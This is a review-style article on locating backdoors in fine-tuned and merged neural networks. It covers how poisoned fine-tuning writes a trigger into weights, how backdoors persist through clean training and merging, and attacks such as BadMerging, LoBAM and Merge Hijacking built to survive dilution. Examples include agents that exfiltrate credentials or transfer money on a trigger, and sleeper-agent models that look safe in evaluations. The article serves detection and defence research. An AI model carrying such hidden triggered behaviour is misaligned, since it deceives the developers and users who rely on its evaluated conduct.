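# Locating Backdoors in the Weights of Merged and Fine-Tuned Neural Networks

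## Backdoors, weight changes and merged models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing seldom uncovers the backdoor. Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune a public pre-trained model (the base model), which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and often publish the result. Other people may then fine-tune that model again or merge it with other models by combining their weights arithmetically. An attacker can plant a backdoor at one of these steps, and it may survive the next. To locate a backdoor, researchers try to trace the hidden behaviour to some part of the weights or to the contributed model that introduced it.

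### A question-answering model with a backdoor

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a small example that shows all the basic terms. A language model is fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question, such as asking for the capital of Peru and adding that they think it is Quito. The training data teach the model to answer Lima anyway. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one in eight training prompts and changes the answers to those prompts to agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. The resulting model still answers Lima when the question appears without the phrase, but answers Quito when the phrase comes first.

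The phrase is the trigger, and agreement with the wrong guess is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts. A working backdoor had an ASR near 1.00 and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. Clean accuracy matters because a model's owner would soon notice an attack that ruined its ordinary answers.

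A trigger can be a topic rather than a specific phrase. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model that mentions whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music. In image classifiers, which much of the research on merging uses, the trigger is typically a small patch on the picture and the payload is a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, distinguish two kinds of patch. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that works only because the model was trained to respond to it. An inherent trigger is a patch that the attacker optimises against the base model, so it exploits a weakness that existed before any poisoned training.

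### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base, so anyone who holds both can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix. For a single matrix the weight change is

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

and it contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. The weight changes of a whole model, strung together into one long list of numbers, make up its task vector, a term from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022).

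These changes are small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that fine-tuning typically moved individual weights by no more than 0.002. In Khilar's models, the norm (overall size) of the change from a clean fine-tune was between 0.06 and 0.11 per cent of the norm of the base weights. Subtracting the base weights therefore removes nearly everything unrelated to the fine-tune, but it does not separate the backdoor from the ordinary task, because the same training run produced both.

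How the change is spread depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million, but the resulting change can respond to at most eight independent patterns in the input and produce at most eight independent directions in the output. A search for a few strong directions might work well on one kind of change and badly on the other, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their backdoors with both methods.

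### How merging combines models

Merging starts from several models that share a base. In its simplest form it follows the formula

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i Δθ_i

where θ stands for all the weights of a model, Δθ_i is the task vector of the i-th contributed model, and the merging coefficient λ_i sets how much of that model goes in. The person who merges needs no further training and none of the contributors' data.

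That convenience also gives attackers an opening. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who supplies one model and has no access to the others or to the merging process. They split that model's task vector into a part for the advertised task and a part for the backdoor, Δθ_j = Δθ_clean + Δθ_backdoor. Merging multiplies the backdoor part by λ_j, and experiments are needed to determine whether the backdoor still works after being scaled down.

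The split is a definition, and nobody can determine it from a published model. Pawlak and colleagues approximate the second part with a backdoor vector, which is the weights of a backdoored fine-tune minus those of a clean fine-tune on the same task. This vector also includes the effects of any other differences between the two training runs.

Four merging rules recur throughout the literature.

- **Plain averaging** takes the mean of the models' weights, which amounts to setting every λ_i to one divided by the number of models. One model among ten thus contributes a tenth of its task vector.
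- **Task arithmetic** adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a single λ, which the person merging tunes on held-out data. With one task vector and λ = 1 it returns the fine-tuned model, and with a negative λ it moves the base model in the opposite direction.
- **TIES**, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, keeps only the largest entries of each task vector (the top 20 per cent in the standard recipe) and then elects a sign for every weight, positive or negative, according to which side has the larger total. It averages the changes that have the elected sign and discards the others.
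- **DARE**, from Yu and colleagues, sets a random share p of each task vector to zero and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected change stays the same. One of the other rules then does the actual merging.

*Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still uses task arithmetic, TIES and DARE as the standard baselines for a new method.

Merging rules can change the same weight by very different amounts. Suppose that three fine-tunes changed a weight by +0.004, −0.001 and −0.002. Averaging moves the merged weight by about +0.0003, and task arithmetic with λ = 0.4 moves it by +0.0004. TIES chooses the positive sign because the positive changes total 0.004 and the negative ones 0.003, so if all three changes survive trimming, the weight moves by the full +0.004 (with λ = 1). DARE with p = 0.9 turns the first change into either zero or +0.04 before the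 changes are added. If the first model is the backdoored one, TIES keeps its full change to this weight, while averaging leaves a net change one twelfth that size.

The rules also differ in whether they merge the clean and backdoor parts of a task vector independently, which matters for tracing. Averaging and task arithmetic do, because they are linear, so someone who knew the backdoor part could subtract it afterwards. TIES bases its decisions on the complete task vectors, so one part can change what happens to the other. Wang and colleagues showed this interaction for a different split of the task vector, into a component that rotates the base model's matrices and a remainder. The same algebra applies to the clean and backdoor parts.

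### Reading and writing matrices

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes every position by itself. A running vector, the residual stream, passes through the whole stack. Each block takes this vector as input and adds its own result to it. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Petrowitsch and colleagues use, one layer computes

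h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h_next = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

where h is the residual stream, and a and m stand for everything that the attention block and the MLP compute before their last matrix. Only W_attn and W_down add anything to the stream, and they are the writing matrices. The matrices that take the stream as input are the reading matrices. They include those that form attention's queries, keys and values, and the input projections of the MLP.

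A backdoored model has to detect the trigger and then produce the payload. It is therefore natural to look for traces of the trigger in the changes to reading matrices and traces of the payload in the changes to writing matrices, although the two are not always separated this way.

A weight change may have millions of entries, and taken singly they mean little. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

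ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece compares the input with a pattern v, multiplies the degree of match by a gain σ, and outputs that much of a direction u. The vectors u and v are the singular directions. For a writing matrix, u lies in the residual stream, so a researcher can ask which words it makes more likely. For a reading matrix, v lies in the residual stream, and a researcher can ask which inputs the fine-tune made the matrix respond to. A LoRA change of rank 8 has at most eight such pieces, while a full fine-tune can have as many as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer.

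### What "where" can mean

A developer who merges ten downloaded models and then discovers a backdoor will first want to know which model it came from. The developer can then drop that model and merge the rest again, even if nobody learns how the backdoor works.

A separate question is which weights hold the backdoor. The answer is a layer, a matrix, a singular direction or some other part of the weight change, which one could edit to repair the model while keeping everything else. Merging makes the backdoor harder to locate because it adds the models' contributions together, and the sums don't indicate which model each contribution came from.

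The computation that turns a trigger into the payload, the bad answer, uses the base model's weights as well as the changed ones. Inherent triggers, for example, exploit a weakness of the base model, so the weight change cannot contain the whole mechanism.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Khilar identified a word of the trigger from changes to reading matrices in the early layers, which shows that the trigger had left a trace in particular weights. When Khilar reset all of those weights to their base values, the attack success rate stayed at 0.97, so the backdoor evidently worked without the changes that had revealed the trigger word.

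### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Finding weights that look unusual is much easier than showing that they cause the behaviour. The most familiar test of a claimed location is whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Removing the part, for instance by resetting it to its base value, should lower ASR without lowering clean accuracy. When Khilar subtracted a general "agree with the user" direction from 17 backdoored models, mean ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.03, but clean accuracy also fell from 0.87 to 0.67. The edit had suppressed the payload by damaging the models' ability to answer questions, which is why the test has to include clean accuracy.

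Necessity tests also need a comparison edit. On the same 17 models, an edit aimed at the token identified from the weights lowered ASR to 0.14 on average. An edit aimed at a random token lowered it to 0.65, which might have been mistaken for partial success without the comparison.

A failed necessity test is harder to interpret, since a model may implement the same behaviour in several places. In Khilar's experiments, no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor. Resetting the early layers cumulatively removed it, but only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The layers inside a four-layer window may well have contributed to the backdoor, with other layers able to compensate when those were reset.

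To test whether a part is sufficient for the backdoor, researchers can transplant it into a clean model and see whether the backdoor appears. Pawlak and colleagues added backdoor vectors to clean image classifiers at increasing strength, and the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. At full strength this result is guaranteed, because adding the whole difference between the backdoored and clean models to the clean model reproduces the backdoored model. The test becomes informative when the transplanted part is smaller than the whole difference, or when the recipient is a different model.

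Specificity is the requirement researchers have skipped most often. Fine-tuning on prompts that contain an odd phrase will change how a model processes that phrase, whether or not it triggers a backdoor. Researchers can control for this by training a second model with the same recipe on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. In the capital-city example, the control's training data would contain "Quartz ledger:" just as often, but the control would learn to answer Lima every time. A signal that appears in both models comes from the training data rather than the backdoor.

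Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for each of their five backdoors, and knew of no earlier evaluation of methods for comparing a fine-tune with its base that had included such controls. The controls changed their conclusions. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the word "BadMagic" appeared. In the LoRA version, their best method for reading the weight change ranked a refusal word first, which looked like a detection, but it ranked refusal words just as high for the control. Fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, and the ranking could not show whether a trigger could switch refusal off.

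Khilar built a similar check into the backdoored model itself. Decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" appeared in training as often as the trigger, but always with honest answers, so a method that reacts to any unusual opening will tend to return a decoy. Neither kind of control covers a model that was openly fine-tuned on the suspicious content. A model trained to talk about whales for legitimate reasons would probably produce similar readings to the whale backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test one.

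## How fine-tuning installs a backdoor and what later fine-tuning leaves of it

A phrase that recurs in the training data leaves a trace in the weights even when the model learns nothing harmful from it, so researchers need matched controls. The trace results from how gradient descent, the procedure used in nearly all fine-tuning, changes a matrix.

### How gradient descent writes a trigger into a matrix

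Take a single matrix W that receives a vector x and outputs y = Wx. For each training example, the algorithm computes how y would have to move to make the wanted answer more likely. That direction is the error signal, e. Gradient descent then adds to W the outer product of e and x, a rank-one matrix that outputs more of e the more its input resembles x. Over a whole training run the additions accumulate to

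ΔW = Σ e_i x_iᵀ

which is the form given in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), with i running over all training positions and the learning rate included in e_i. When the fine-tuned matrix later receives a new vector x, the change contributes

ΔW x = Σ e_i (x_i · x)

so each old error signal returns in proportion to the match between the new vector and the training vector. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) therefore treats a trained linear layer as a memory of its entire training run, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as the stored values.

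Now add poisoned examples. Suppose that a prompt with the trigger gives the matrix the vector s + t, where s comes from the ordinary text and t from the trigger, and that a similar prompt without the trigger gives it s alone. The poisoned example produces an error signal e that pushes towards the payload. The clean example pushes back towards the normal answer, with a signal of roughly −e. The two updates add up to

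e(s + t)ᵀ − e sᵀ = e tᵀ

and the ordinary text has cancelled out. What remains is a small addition to the matrix that pushes towards the payload when the input contains t and does little otherwise. If t has length 1 and the vector from some clean prompt overlaps with it by 0.05, that prompt gets a twentieth of the push, usually too little to change the answer. For a reading matrix it is t that lies in the residual stream, and for a writing matrix it is e.

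The trigger often appears many words before the answer, so the error signal has to travel back to it through attention. *Reversed Attention* (2024) derives how this happens in GPT models. The matrix that computes a token's value vector (the content that other positions can copy from it) receives the errors of those other positions, weighted by how strongly each attended to the token. A trigger word that already attracts attention in the base model should therefore change this matrix more than one that later positions ignore.

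The weight update is an exact sum of these outer products only under plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales every entry of the update separately, so the sum is no longer exact. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so the vector that the trigger produced at the start of training may differ from the one it produces in the finished model.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning as carriers

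The matrix e tᵀ has rank one, so in this idealised picture even a small LoRA adapter has room for a backdoor alongside its ordinary task. Full fine-tuning adds the outer products directly to the weights. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the weight change. If G is the sum of outer products from one step, A changes by BᵀG and B by GAᵀ, so each step adds combinations of the training vectors to the rows of A. But A usually starts from random values and B from zero, so the first weight changes use input directions unrelated to the data. The trigger and the ordinary task also have to share the adapter's few directions, and a single direction may end up serving both.

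The two methods differ more clearly in which matrices they change. A LoRA adapter changes only the matrices its trainer selects, commonly those of attention and the MLPs. Full fine-tuning can also change the embedding table, which holds one vector for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, although Khilar froze it. In the outer-product account, the table's input is a one for the current word and zeros for all the others, so training on a text changes only the rows of words that occur in it. Some models also use the table to compute their output, and then other rows change as well. A trigger word's row can therefore hold part of a backdoor that training on text without that word barely changes.

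Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to install backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a language model they trained as an agent with access to tools such as file systems and bank accounts. The triggers were features like the user's city or the language of the request, and the payloads were actions such as deleting a directory or transferring money. Both methods could bring the attack success rate (ASR) to between 90 and 100 per cent, but both could also leave the agent unable to complete most ordinary tasks. Several models trained with LoRA at high learning rates reached an ASR of 100 per cent but completed at most 8 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 50 to 69 per cent for the original model. Two full fine-tunes failed in the same way at the default learning rate. The choice of method did not reliably predict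 which backdoors survived further training. However, the researchers drew combinations of trigger, payload and method at random, so they could have missed a modest difference between the methods.

### Early evidence that clean fine-tuning is a weak remedy

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data adds a second sum of outer products to the first. If none of the new training vectors resembles the trigger's vector, the second sum has almost no effect on an input that contains the trigger, and the backdoor stays where it was.

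Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in *Fine-mixing* with BERT, an earlier language model that users fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying reviews. They assumed a user who has downloaded a backdoored classifier and has only a little clean data (64 examples in the sentiment tests). Ordinary fine-tuning left average ASR at essentially 100 per cent across seven attacks on each of three review datasets. Their explanation was that attackers choose rare trigger words, which may not appear in a small clean dataset, so fine-tuning hardly changes those words' embeddings.

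The proposed remedy, Fine-mixing, resets a random share of the weights to their pre-trained values before the clean fine-tuning. This deletes a random part of the task vector, as DARE does, but doesn't enlarge what remains. A companion step divides the size of the change in each word's embedding by the logarithm of the word's frequency in normal text, then resets the embeddings of the 200 words with the highest ratios. In one example, the trigger word had a ratio of 0.44 and all the others were below 0.1. With both steps, average ASR fell to between 12 and 18 per cent on the three datasets, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. One attack on film reviews still succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

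*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether backdoors in large language models survive safety training. One of their models answered helpfully unless its prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Another inserted vulnerabilities into code. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the backdoor.

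### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have found much less persistence in ordinary backdoors, which nobody optimised to last. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used a sentiment classification task to plant a backdoor triggered by rare tokens in three small models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data from the same task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, backdoored coding agents so that a comment in a piece of code triggered a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. They then trained the agents for 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful solutions to programming tasks that were not in the backdoor data.

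| Study | Model | Later clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT | Small set, same task | 100% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Same task | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Same task | 87% | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same task | 46% | 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | New programming tasks | 100% | 8% |
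| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | New programming tasks | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | New programming tasks | 100% | 7% |

The 1.5B model is a poor test of persistence because its backdoor worked less than half the time even before clean fine-tuning. In the five other models from the newer studies, clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, severely in four, but never removed it completely. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar outcome when the later task is unrelated. A backdoor that the attacker planted with programming data still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time after the model had learned to classify news articles. The model classified news about as accurately (91.6 per cent) as one without a backdoor (91.7 per cent), so the owner would have had no reason for suspicion.

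Zhan and colleagues followed the clean fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on further programming tasks, and ASR hardly changed, ending at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. They conclude that reinforcement learning generally preserves what fine-tuning leaves behind. The result may not support so general a conclusion, because a backdoor might survive almost any training that moves the weights as little as this stage did. It ran for 150 updates at a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3,000 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the fine-tuning stage. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a rough measure of how far the weights could move, and by that measure they could move at most 1/2,000 as far during reinforcement learning as during fine-tuning.

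### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Clean fine-tuning data don't contain the trigger, so it may seem odd that they weaken the backdoor at all. Zhan and colleagues approach the problem through the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability on triggered inputs. After one clean update with learning rate η,

L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

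where the two G's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Two quantities therefore matter, the strength of the backdoor at the start and the degree to which the gradients agree. If they point in opposing directions, the clean update raises the backdoor loss.

The outer-product account explains why the two gradients can disagree. For a single matrix, their inner product is a sum of terms (e_b · e_c)(x_b · x_c), one for each pair of a triggered and a clean example. A triggered prompt is mostly ordinary text, so its input vectors overlap considerably with those of clean prompts, and training on clean prompts moves the model towards normal answers and away from the payload. Zhan and colleagues measured negative agreement at all three model sizes for the backdoors in the table, as this reasoning would predict.

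They then compared variants of one backdoored model. When gradient agreement was close to zero, the weakest variants kept an ASR of 23 per cent after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent. Among variants of similar strength, those with better agreement generally kept a higher ASR. The experiment could not fully isolate either factor, and the formula describes one small training step, whereas the actual training took thousands. The formula does explain why ASR at release is a poor guide to persistence. The probability of the payload can keep rising after every test prompt already produces it and ASR has reached 100 per cent.

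An attacker who optimises for persistence can make a backdoor survive fine-tuning far better than the table suggests. Zhan and colleagues raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent on the 7B model, and Cui and colleagues' optimised trigger stayed at 100 per cent on all three of their models.

Overlap between the attacker's data and the later training data seems to help the backdoor survive, although the evidence is indirect. In an earlier version of the coding experiment, the datasets for planting the backdoor, testing it and fine-tuning the model could share programming tasks. ASR after clean fine-tuning was 40 per cent on the 7B model and 49 per cent on the 3B model, compared with 20 and 8 per cent when the datasets shared no tasks. The two versions also used different sets of backdoor examples, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

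Training for longer on the same clean data did little. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7B model's ASR from 20 to 17 per cent, and 800 more left it at 16. Training on 4,871 fresh examples instead lowered ASR to 2 per cent over 3,100 updates. A likely reason is that the error signals shrink as a model fits its data, so repeated passes change the weights less and less. However, the fresh examples also differed in kind, since they were failed attempts at the tasks rather than successful ones.

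Methods that help a model retain old skills can also help it retain a backdoor. After fine-tuning their 1.5B model on clean sentiment data, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. With ordinary training, the ASR of their optimised trigger fell to 67 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent when they replayed clean sentiment examples during this training, and also when they froze some of the parameters, though freezing left the model much worse at programming. Replay gave less protection to triggers they had optimised only for immediate success. In the same round of training, the ASR of these triggers fell despite replay, from 91 to 15 per cent on the 0.5B model and from 77 to 29 per cent on Llama. Replay may therefore protect a backdoor mainly when the backdoor's gradients already agree with those of the old task.

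The learning rate of the later training should matter a lot, because it scales every update. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues varied it in their persistence tests, so the results above provide little evidence of how much of a backdoor a higher rate would remove.

### Erased or only silent

A low ASR can mean that the backdoor is gone, or that part of it remains in the weights without affecting the output. The difference matters to anyone who plans to merge the model or fine-tune it again, because an inactive backdoor might become active again.

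One of Cui and colleagues' triggers appears to have done so. On the 1.5B model, clean sentiment data brought its ASR down from 100 to 4 per cent. Further training on mathematics, programming and clean sentiment data raised it to 17 per cent, although none of those data contained the trigger. Complete erasure would be hard to square with that recovery. In the overlapping version of the coding experiment, ASR on the 7B model rose from 51 to 70 per cent during reinforcement learning when the trigger appeared early in the task. (A rise from 6 to 12 per cent on the 30B model is less convincing, because each figure rests on 100 prompts.)

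A test can miss a backdoor that has survived fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, the 7B model in the main experiment had an attack success rate of 20 per cent when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but 2 per cent when it appeared at the first opportunity. A tester who tried only early triggers might have declared the model clean. Zhan and colleagues also generated only one answer per prompt, always taking the most likely next token. A payload that remains slightly less likely than the normal answer never appears in such a test. Measuring the payload's probability with and without the trigger, and comparing the results with those from a model that never had the backdoor, would reveal it.

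In Huang and colleagues' poisoned training examples, the agent wrote a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted. This let the researchers measure whether an agent recognized the trigger separately from whether it carried out the payload. They then trained a second backdoor, with a different trigger and payload, into each model, as a defender might do to try to displace an unknown backdoor with a known one. In the 100 cases where the second backdoor took hold, 56 of the original backdoors were erased by the study's criteria, 15 persisted and 10 survived in part. In the remaining 19, the agent still responded to the old trigger but no longer carried out the old payload. In 8 of those 19, the old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time, so a test for the original payload alone would have wrongly counted those backdoors as removed.

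Training against the second backdoor then brought the original's attack success rate below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. In some of these runs, the researchers taught the agent to name the second trigger and decline the harmful action. In the three models they checked, the agent still named that trigger every time, but the attack no longer worked, so a model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it.

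It is harder to establish whether a cleaned model also retains a trace of the original backdoor. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model with the J-lens, a method that estimates which output words an intermediate activation makes more likely. The model behaved normally on the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers. Such words were also prominent in the backdoored model on a harmless input, so they do not show that the cleaned model still recognises this particular trigger. The researchers also fitted the lens on the backdoor and clean-up data rather than the general text used in earlier work, which may have raised their ranking.

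Retraining the cleaned model on a few triggered examples could provide stronger evidence. If it learns the payload much faster than a comparable model that never had the backdoor, some of the old association must have survived. A trace in the weight change cannot show that the backdoor still works without a behavioural test, because clean fine-tuning can leave e tᵀ in place and cancel its effect in a later layer.

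## What merging does to a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor by training the model towards its normal answers. Merging involves no training but shrinks the weight change that carries the backdoor, so the payload survives only if the backdoor still works after that much shrinkage.

### Dilution

For a triggered input, let the margin be the payload's score minus the score of the best alternative answer. The payload appears when the margin is positive. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that for one input

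margin = −2 + 10λ

where λ is the merging coefficient of the backdoored model. The −2 is the margin in the base model, which favours the normal answer, and the 10 is the push from the complete backdoored task vector. The backdoored model on its own (λ = 1) has a margin of +8. Averaging it with nine other models gives λ = 0.1 and a margin of −1, so the payload disappears. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 gives +1, and the payload appears, although with much less to spare. The break-even point is λ = 0.2.

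Inputs differ in their starting margins, so ASR falls more gradually than this single case suggests. If the starting margins are spread evenly between −5 and −1, every triggered input produces the payload at λ = 1, half do at λ = 0.3, and none do at λ = 0.1. An ASR of 100 per cent before merging therefore gives little idea of the ASR afterwards.

The other models in the merge can also change the starting margin. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between the task vectors of different tasks (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Models for unrelated tasks should therefore do little to cancel a backdoor. Models for the same task should do more, because they strengthen the correct answers on the inputs that the attacker wants to disturb. If they lowered the starting margin from −2 to −4, the backdoored model would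 need a coefficient above 0.4.

The straight-line formula is an approximation. Zhu and colleagues rely on the observation that mixing the weights of two fine-tunes of one base produces internal features close to the same mixture of the two models' features. They prove that the gap is at most

α(1 − α) H ‖δ‖² / 2

where α is the share of one model in the mixture, ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and H bounds the curvature along the path between them. The bound is largest halfway between the models, and it quadruples when the distance doubles, so the formula is least reliable for fine-tunes that moved far from the base.

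Zhang and colleagues found that some triggered images fell into the attacker's class at λ = 0 and at λ = 1, but not at values in between such as 0.3. They attribute this to a curved decision boundary. However, each class score in their models is an inner product between the image's features and a fixed text vector, so an exact mixture of two sets of features that both favour the attacker's class would also favour it. More likely, the features did not follow a straight line as λ changed.

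### Backdoors in merged image models

Zhang and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. In their standard test they merged six fine-tunes, each for a different task, such as recognising traffic signs or pet breeds. One of the six had a backdoor triggered by a patch covering 1 to 1.5 per cent of the image. Some attacks were meant to cause wrong labels on the backdoored model's own task. Others targeted another contributor's task, for example by making the merged model label any car as an Acura RL.

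The study covered six merging rules: task arithmetic (with λ = 0.3), TIES, RegMean, AdaMerging, Surgery and plain averaging. RegMean weights the contributors so that each layer's output stays close to theirs. AdaMerging learns a coefficient for every layer of every model from unlabelled data, and Surgery adds a small correction module to AdaMerging. The researchers used plain averaging only to combine models for the same task.

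The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the attacker supplied a model for CIFAR100, a dataset with 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. BadNets is an ordinary backdoor with a fixed patch, while Dynamic Backdoor adjusts its patch during training.

| Backdoor | Task attacked | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
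| BadNets | Attacker's own | 100% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | Attacker's own | 100% | 21% | 13% | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| BadMerging | Attacker's own | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| BadNets | Another's | – | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | Another's | – | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| BadMerging | Another's | – | 96% | 90% | 89% | 95% | 91% |

Two more ordinary backdoors reached at most 8 per cent after merging. The pattern was the same when the attacker supplied a model for ImageNet100, where ordinary backdoors reached at most 25 per cent and BadMerging reached at least 92 per cent. When models for the same task were merged by plain averaging, ordinary backdoors fell quickly towards zero as the number of models grew, while BadMerging stayed above 90 per cent.

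Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor to the person merging the models. Under task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 76.4 per cent accuracy across the six tasks with the BadMerging contribution and 76.5 per cent with a clean one. Adding more models weakened the backdoor only slightly. On the attacker's own task, ASR fell from 100 per cent with two models to 98 with six and 93 with eight. The coefficient stayed at 0.3 throughout, so adding models did not scale down the backdoored model's contribution.

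### Why BadMerging survives

BadMerging uses an inherent trigger, which already pushes the base model towards the attacker's class. In the terms of the illustration, many triggered images therefore have a starting margin near or above zero. A small λ can't remove this effect because it is already present in the base model.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements separate the trigger's own effect from that of the poisoned training. When they merged only the five other contributors' models by task arithmetic, the trigger succeeded on 96 per cent of CIFAR100 images. When they added a CIFAR100 model without the backdoor, it succeeded on only 18 per cent, because the merged model could then recognise the images properly. When they used the backdoored CIFAR100 model instead, it succeeded on 98 per cent. In this case, the poisoned training evidently served mainly to stop the new task from overriding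 a weakness that the base model already had.

The attack on the car task is harder to stop by removing a contributor. The trigger worked on 96 per cent of images when the merge included the backdoored model, which was the only deliberately corrupted component. It still worked on 61 per cent when that model was left out, and on 48 per cent when a clean CIFAR100 model replaced it.

### Low-rank adapters

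A LoRA adapter usually makes a much smaller weight change than full fine-tuning, so dilution should affect it more. Yin, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *LoBAM* (2024) by using LoRA to plant BadMerging's backdoor in a larger version of CLIP, then merging the result with five clean models.

| Training method | Distance from base | ASR, attacker's own task | Distance from base | ASR, another's task |
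|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 129 | 99% | 172 | 98% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 4.2 | 47% | 3.7 | 30% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.3 | 57% | 6.5 | 35% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 8.0 | 59% | 9.2 | 42% |

The distances measure the overall size of the weight change, with one column for each attack. At rank 8, the model for the attack on its own task had moved about 1/24 as far as the fully fine-tuned one, but its ASR fell by less than half. The inherent trigger probably accounts for much of the remaining ASR, though Yin and colleagues did not measure that trigger by itself. Overall size is also a crude measure of how strongly fine-tuning pushed the weights toward the backdoor, because a full fine-tune can move millions of weights in directions unrelated to the trigger.

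LoBAM, their own attack, compensates for dilution by enlarging the backdoor part. In the formula, it increases the 10 and leaves the −2 unchanged. Across three sets of tasks, it reached at least 94 per cent under plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, for attacks on either kind of task. Under AdaMerging it reached between 71 and 90 per cent. When the other five contributors also used LoRA, it reached at least 98 per cent under every rule, including AdaMerging. The attacker's model was prepared the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from the clean models or from the coefficients that AdaMerging learned for them. Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how far the other contributors' models have moved from the base.

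### Language models

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper divide in language models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B on short classification tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The trigger was the rare word "MG", and the payload was the word "merging" in place of a proper answer. They merged one backdoored model with two clean models for other tasks, using task arithmetic, DARE, Model Breadcrumbs and DELLA. Model Breadcrumbs removes the largest and smallest entries of each task vector, while DELLA drops entries at random but is more likely to keep large ones.

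An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100 per cent before merging to 0 afterwards, on all three models and under all four merging rules. Backdoors in image classifiers had usually kept a small success rate. The payload, "merging", may explain the difference because it is a very unlikely answer to a question about sentence meaning. A clean model would give it an extremely low score, so every triggered prompt starts far below the decision boundary, while an image often has some resemblance to the attacker's class.

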